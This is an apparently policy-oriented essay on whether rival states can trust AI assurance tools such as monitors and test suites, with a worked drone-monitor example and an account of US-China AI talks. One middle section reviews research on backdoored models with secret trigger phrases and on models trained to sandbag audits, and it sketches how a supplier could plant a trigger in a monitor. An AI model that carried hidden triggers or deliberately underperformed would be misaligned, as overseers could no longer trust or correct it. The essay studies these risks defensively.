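A state that receives ordinary software can ask for the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Its engineers can study the code, build the program from it themselves and run it on a machine they control. They also avoid the sampling problem that Pakistan would have had with a shipment of locks. They need to check only one copy thoroughly, because they can confirm in seconds that the other copies are identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each.

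Britain tried this with a supplier it distrusted. In 2010 the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its source code, overseen by the British authorities. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance. The staff had found serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. The staff also could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

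Britain therefore learned a good deal from inspection about Huawei's competence, but much less about its intentions. An accidental flaw can let an intruder in as easily as a deliberate one, and a clever supplier would make a backdoor look like a mistake. The second difficulty is easier to solve, because a supplier can write its software so that anyone who builds it from the same source gets exactly the same program. Even then, the recipient has to trust the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned in a 1984 lecture that a rigged compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source was clean, so a wary state should use its own compiler.

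Openness also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Other programmers could have examined the project at any time, but the backdoor had been in released versions for about five weeks when Freund found it. He had become suspicious because logging in to a computer was taking about half a second longer than it should. An assurance tool for a government would probably get closer scrutiny than a free compression program, though a well-funded supplier would also hide a backdoor more carefully.

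### Why a trained model is harder to check

Many AI monitors are themselves AI models. A company might train one to read users' requests to a chatbot and flag those that ask for help with a weapon. The code that runs such a model is short and readable, but the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, which no engineer can read as instructions. A dishonest supplier could train the monitor to work properly except when a request contains a secret phrase. Finding that phrase by trial and error would be even less practical than trying every twelve-digit code on a PAL.

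Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and two colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A supplier can put a backdoor into any model that sorts inputs into classes, as a monitor does, so that testing will not reveal it. Even someone who can query both the clean model and the altered one cannot feasibly find an input on which their answers differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which banks and software companies already rely on.

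That first result covers only people who can question the model, and someone who could examine its inner workings might still notice the change. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a person with the complete model and its training data could not feasibly tell whether it had a backdoor. This depends on further assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. Nobody has proved the same for today's language models, which are much more complex.

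The theorems show only that some backdoors escape detection. A supplier might use a cruder one that the recipient could find, or make a mistake. In 2024 Goldwasser and a different group of colleagues also showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, although their proofs apply only to certain mathematically well-behaved tasks. Removal may be more useful than detection, since the recipient wants a safe monitor more than it wants to catch the supplier.

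In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an American AI company, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could question the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data. This suggests that a recipient should insist on access to both. But the hidden objective affected the model's ordinary answers, which gave the teams clues. A monitor triggered by one secret phrase would behave normally until it received that phrase.

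In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that can often reconstruct a backdoor's secret phrase without knowing anything about it beforehand. Trying every possible phrase would be infeasible, but models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour, and the scanner uses this to recover the phrase. It needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Its success is good evidence that it works on the kinds of backdoor researchers have planted for study, but weaker evidence that it would find one designed by an intelligence agency that had read the paper.

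The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a less encouraging result. In its *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to deliberately underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. The exercise was about concealed ability rather than secret phrases, but a monitor that secretly underperformed would be a serious problem for whoever relied on it.

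Inspecting a trained model can therefore lower a recipient's suspicion but cannot yet remove it. That may be enough for a tool with modest access and limited consequences. But a government might refuse a tool that could blind or disable a military system even if only a few per cent of doubt remained, as Pakistan could have refused a lock.

### How an open test suite can mislead

A supplier can mislead a recipient without hidden code or a trained model, simply by not disclosing a gap in a test suite. Suppose a suite contains 1,000 questions about ten kinds of misuse, and an AI system handles 990 of them safely. The score of 99 per cent does not measure how the system handles an eleventh kind that the suite leaves out. If the supplier knows that the system is vulnerable to this kind of misuse and wants it to remain vulnerable, the supplier only has to keep quiet. The recipient's engineers may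 even make matters worse by working to improve the score while neglecting what the suite does not cover.

The engineers could not find the omission by reading every question, because they would have to know already what was missing. An honest supplier would leave gaps too. Its staff might write all the questions in English and so miss a system that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Urdu. They might withhold questions about biological weapons because readers could learn too much from them, or questions about hacking because those would reveal what their own country's intelligence agencies can do. The recipient has no sure way to tell these gaps from ones left in bad faith, but it can add its own questions to the suite.

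## How could an AI assurance tool be offered so that a wary state would use it?

A wary state is most likely to use an assurance tool if it can build the tool itself, run it on its own machines and keep the results. Written principles and open-source software meet those conditions, and they suit incident reporting, record-keeping and many kinds of testing. They work less well for a monitor deep inside a weapon, because engineers have to adjust the monitor to a system that the state wants to hide. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and Washington expects it to cover testing methods. Neither government appears to have published any method it got from the other.

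### Five ways to offer a tool

| Form of offer | What the supplier reveals | What the recipient reveals | What the recipient must still trust | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The idea | Nothing, not even whether it uses them | That the advice is sound and leaves out nothing important | Incident definitions, rules on records and human approval |
| Open-source tools that the recipient builds | The whole tool, to everyone | Nothing, unless it asks for help | The code it has not checked, and the choice of tests | Test suites, record-keeping software |
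| Answers about the recipient's own design | A little with each answer | Its plans and the problems it is stuck on | The adviser's honesty and discretion | Monitors and locks that the recipient has already begun |
| Joint development with local manufacture | Working methods and some know-how | Parts of its system, and who its engineers are | The advice, and any part it cannot make at home | Monitors that need careful adjustment |
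| Supply through a third country | Whatever the intermediary learns | Whatever the intermediary needs to know | The intermediary, and anyone who can put pressure on it | Training, audits, ready-made tests |

The United States has itself relied on a foreign design that it could read and build. In 2000 NIST, the American standards agency, chose a cipher by two Belgian researchers as the national encryption standard, after cryptographers around the world had spent about two years trying to break it and 14 rivals. In 2003 the National Security Agency (NSA) approved it for top-secret information. The NSA could study the mathematics and check each device that used the cipher, so it did not need to trust the Belgians. Few AI safety methods are as compact as a cipher, so a state reading about one will find it harder to judge whether the method is sound.

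A supplier can also offer a procedure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, has spent about five years urging nuclear-armed states to commission independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their own weapons. It has discussed the idea in Beijing. A government could commission such a review, choose the reviewers itself and share none of the findings with foreigners.

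Inspect, a program for testing AI models, is a working example of open-source release. The tester supplies questions, a way of putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, and a government can run it on an isolated computer with its own model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international network of government AI safety institutes used Inspect in a pilot test, along with Project Moonshot, a tool from Singapore. The members of the network were on good terms, so the test is weak evidence that a rival would use either program.

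Inspect also lets a supplier share the harmless part of a test without the sensitive part. Britain can publish the program but withhold its questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and the recipient can write its own questions. The recipient still has to check the other open-source packages that Inspect relies on, because any of them could contain a backdoor, as XZ Utils did.

Releasing an assurance tool as open source would fit Beijing's public position. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged other countries in July to use open-source AI and later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Chinese officials would find it awkward to reject open code in principle, although they could still object to American code. A government that distrusts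 China would need to check Chinese tools just as carefully.

An adviser who answers questions, as American scientists did when they gave France negative guidance, learns what the recipient is building. The recipient's engineers could hide some of this by asking about a stand-in, such as a commercial AI model with similar weaknesses. They could also mix in questions whose answers they already know, to test whether the adviser is honest.

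American and Russian engineers jointly developed TOBOS, the container monitor that Russia built itself. In AI, rivals might jointly develop a tool to verify an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could plant a "verification backdoor" in such a tool, a flaw that would later let that rival pretend to comply. They suggest developing these tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

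Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own for the visitors. An AI agreement could similarly have the recipient provide the computer that runs a foreign inspector's test.

Supply through a third country helps only if the recipient trusts that country more than the original supplier. A state that distrusts Britain could choose Singapore's Moonshot over Britain's Inspect. But being based in neutral Switzerland probably helped Crypto AG sell rigged cipher machines. Third countries may also have to follow American rules. American restrictions keep the Dutch company ASML from selling its newest chip-making machines to China, according to 世界新聞網's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*, which also reports that the Dutch and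 Chinese foreign ministers agreed in November 2026 to support multilateral governance of military AI.

Buying monitors from two countries that distrust each other would not solve the problem. If either monitor can halt the system, the recipient has two possible kill switches. If the system halts only when both monitors send a halt signal, either supplier can disable the safeguard by blocking its own monitor's signal.

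### Which subjects carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of rivals working together on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged four subjects against these risks. Research on verification (ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used) and shared protocols (written procedures and definitions) looked easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

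Protocols are fairly safe because they record what both sides already know. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, without seeing each other's systems. But states and companies try to shape international standards to their own advantage. Evaluations are harder, partly because testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may draw on secret knowledge of those weapons.

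This ranking is the judgement of 22 researchers, all of whom list Western affiliations. They assessed the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later work. A Chinese official might worry less than they do about leaks of American secrets and more about backdoors.

How far a tool reaches into the recipient's system also matters more than its subject. A watermark that identifies AI-made pictures and a device that measures how much work a chip has done are both verification tools, but a wary state would see the device as much closer to a PAL. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that developing such hardware could require deep knowledge of each side's technology, though they cite proposals for mechanisms that might work without that knowledge.

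### A monitor that halts a drone

An invented case shows how the forms differ. A state has a drone that identifies and attacks military vehicles. Its engineers tested the targeting model over desert and farmland in clear weather, and the army now wants to fly the drone over a snow-covered town. A foreign government offers a monitor that compares the camera's images with a record of the tests. If the scene differs too much, the monitor blocks the weapon and the drone circles until an operator decides what to do.

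The army would have good reason to refuse a finished monitor. The supplier could train it to halt the drone whenever a certain pattern appeared on camera, then give the pattern to the enemy to paint on its vehicles. Test flights would be unlikely to reveal this. A PAL would have been harder to exploit this way, because its supplier would have struggled to send a signal to a warhead in a bunker, whereas a drone's camera is pointed at enemy territory all day.

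Even an honest supplier would learn too much, because to set up the monitor it would need the record of tested conditions, which shows where the drone is reliable and, by omission, where it may fail. The army might also worry that an enemy who knew how the monitor worked could halt the drone with smoke or unfamiliar camouflage.

A state could build the monitor from a published specification without installing a foreign part or handing over the record. The specification could include instructions to record the conditions tested, compare them with the camera's view during flight and block the weapon when the difference passes a limit. It could also include instructions to keep the monitor separate from the targeting model, so that one fault does not disable both, and to decide in advance what the drone does if it loses contact with its operator. Engineers who had never thought of such a monitor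 would get most of the idea from a few pages, much as Soviet designers could from the American disclosures about PALs.

They would then have to choose the limit. Suppose the drone flies 1,000 missions, 100 of them in untested conditions. A strict limit might halt 90 of those 100, but also 90 of the 900 ordinary missions, so half of all halts would be needless. Crews might switch off the monitor because it interrupts them so often. A looser limit might halt only nine ordinary missions but let 40 of the 100 in untested conditions continue. The specification cannot give the right limit, because that depends on the army's camera, its targeting model and where it fights.

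The engineers would also have to decide what counts as "different". A monitor that compares colours and brightness might not distinguish snow from pale sand, and so let the drone continue. Another might detect the snow but not that the vehicles in the street are ambulances. People who have built such monitors will have seen many failures like these, and much of what they learned is tacit knowledge.

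The supplier could go further and release the program that trains a monitor as open-source software, with an example monitor trained on public aerial photographs. The army should discard the example, which could contain a hidden backdoor, and train its own monitor on its own footage. Its engineers would then need to check only the training program's code.

They would probably need to talk to foreign experts about the remaining problems. They might ask whether to compare the pictures themselves or the signals inside the targeting model, though the experts would learn something about the drone from each such question.

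Joint work on a civilian machine would expose less. Engineers from both countries could build a monitor for a drone that searches for lost hikers, test it in snow and fog, and publish the results. Each side would then privately apply what it had learned to its own weapons. The army would still have to set its own limit, but its engineers would already have made many of the likely mistakes on the drone, working alongside experienced people. A third country could host this project. But the army would still have the same reasons to refuse a finished monitor sold by a company there.

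### Objections to sharing safety methods

A safety method can make a rival's AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance. The drone monitor has the same problem, because engineers can use its record of halts to see which conditions they should train for next.

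A supplier can limit this by sharing methods that add little capability, such as incident definitions and record-keeping rules. Much of the other research is already shared. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese scientists have been American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors since 2017, and that this collaboration includes AI safety. The objection is much more serious for tests that explain how to do something dangerous and safeguards that remove a weapon's main weakness.

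Sharing a principle can prevent more wrongful strikes than offering a finished tool if the state is much more likely to act on the principle. Suppose a finished monitor would prevent 80 per cent of wrongful strikes in untested conditions, but the army is only 5 per cent likely to install it. The expected reduction is 4 per cent. If a home-made version would prevent 30 per cent and the army is 50 per cent likely to build it, the expected reduction is 15 per cent, almost four times as much. However, the state may adopt the principle badly or ignore it, and the supplier may never find out.

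These invented figures don't account for false confidence. A crew that relies on a poor monitor may watch the screen less carefully than a crew with no monitor. So the supplier should publish tests along with the principle, such as recorded flights through fog and snow that a sound monitor ought to stop, so that the army can detect a bad design before relying on it.

A harder objection to answer is that better safeguards may encourage a state to use dangerous systems earlier or more often. Peter Feaver feared that locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons assembled. If the monitor cuts the chance of a wrongful strike on each mission by 60 per cent, but the army responds by flying three times as many missions, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises by 20 per cent. The monitor reduces the expected number only if the army flies less than two and a half times as many missions as before.

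A supplier cannot know this number in advance, but it can offer help first with systems already in heavy use, where a safeguard can add less risk. It can also favour safeguards that slow the system down, such as requiring an officer to approve each attack. If the army is still deciding whether to field the drone, withholding the monitor may be safer.

A government may also cite backdoors as an excuse to avoid any restraint, and outsiders could not tell whether China did so in its dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip. A supplier can test such a claim by offering a version of the tool with no foreign parts, such as a public document. Few people will believe a state that rejects a document because it might hide a kill switch, though the state can still object that the advice is wrong or too expensive to follow.

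Some suspicion is reasonable even when the offer is only to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials say safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Published principles avoid this problem because the recipient does not have to answer.

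### What the US-China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current dialogue began as part of trade talks held from 20 to 23 September 2026. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue, held a first exchange on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

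The White House announced the result on 25 September, during Xi's state visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's State Council kept the word "AI", but the two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise nearly match. In the quoted passages, the two governments promise an exchange of views and the incident channel, but do not mention sharing safety methods.

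Bessent went further in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could mean anything from reading out already public policies to handing over test software.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said more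 generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. This matters for the invented drone, whose operator makes a decision only when the monitor halts it. One government could say that a human is involved, while the other could object that the drone carries out most of its attacks without a human decision.

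The dialogue's second session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the session took place or anyone exchanged testing practices there.

Outside experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A voluntary specification or an open-source tool would not conflict with that position, because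 neither would bind anyone.

The incident channel may also help with assurance tools. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. They would work on a protocol, one of the subjects Bucknall and colleagues consider less risky, and would get to know their counterparts. According to Jeffrey Ding's theory, such contact makes it easier to share complex tools later, but politics can end the contact, as it did the American exchange with Chinese weapons scientists.

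Military officers might be better partners for something like the drone monitor than the trade officials who lead the AI dialogue. Two US-China military working groups, on crisis communications and unsafe encounters, met in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but officials in Washington disagreed about it and progress was slow.
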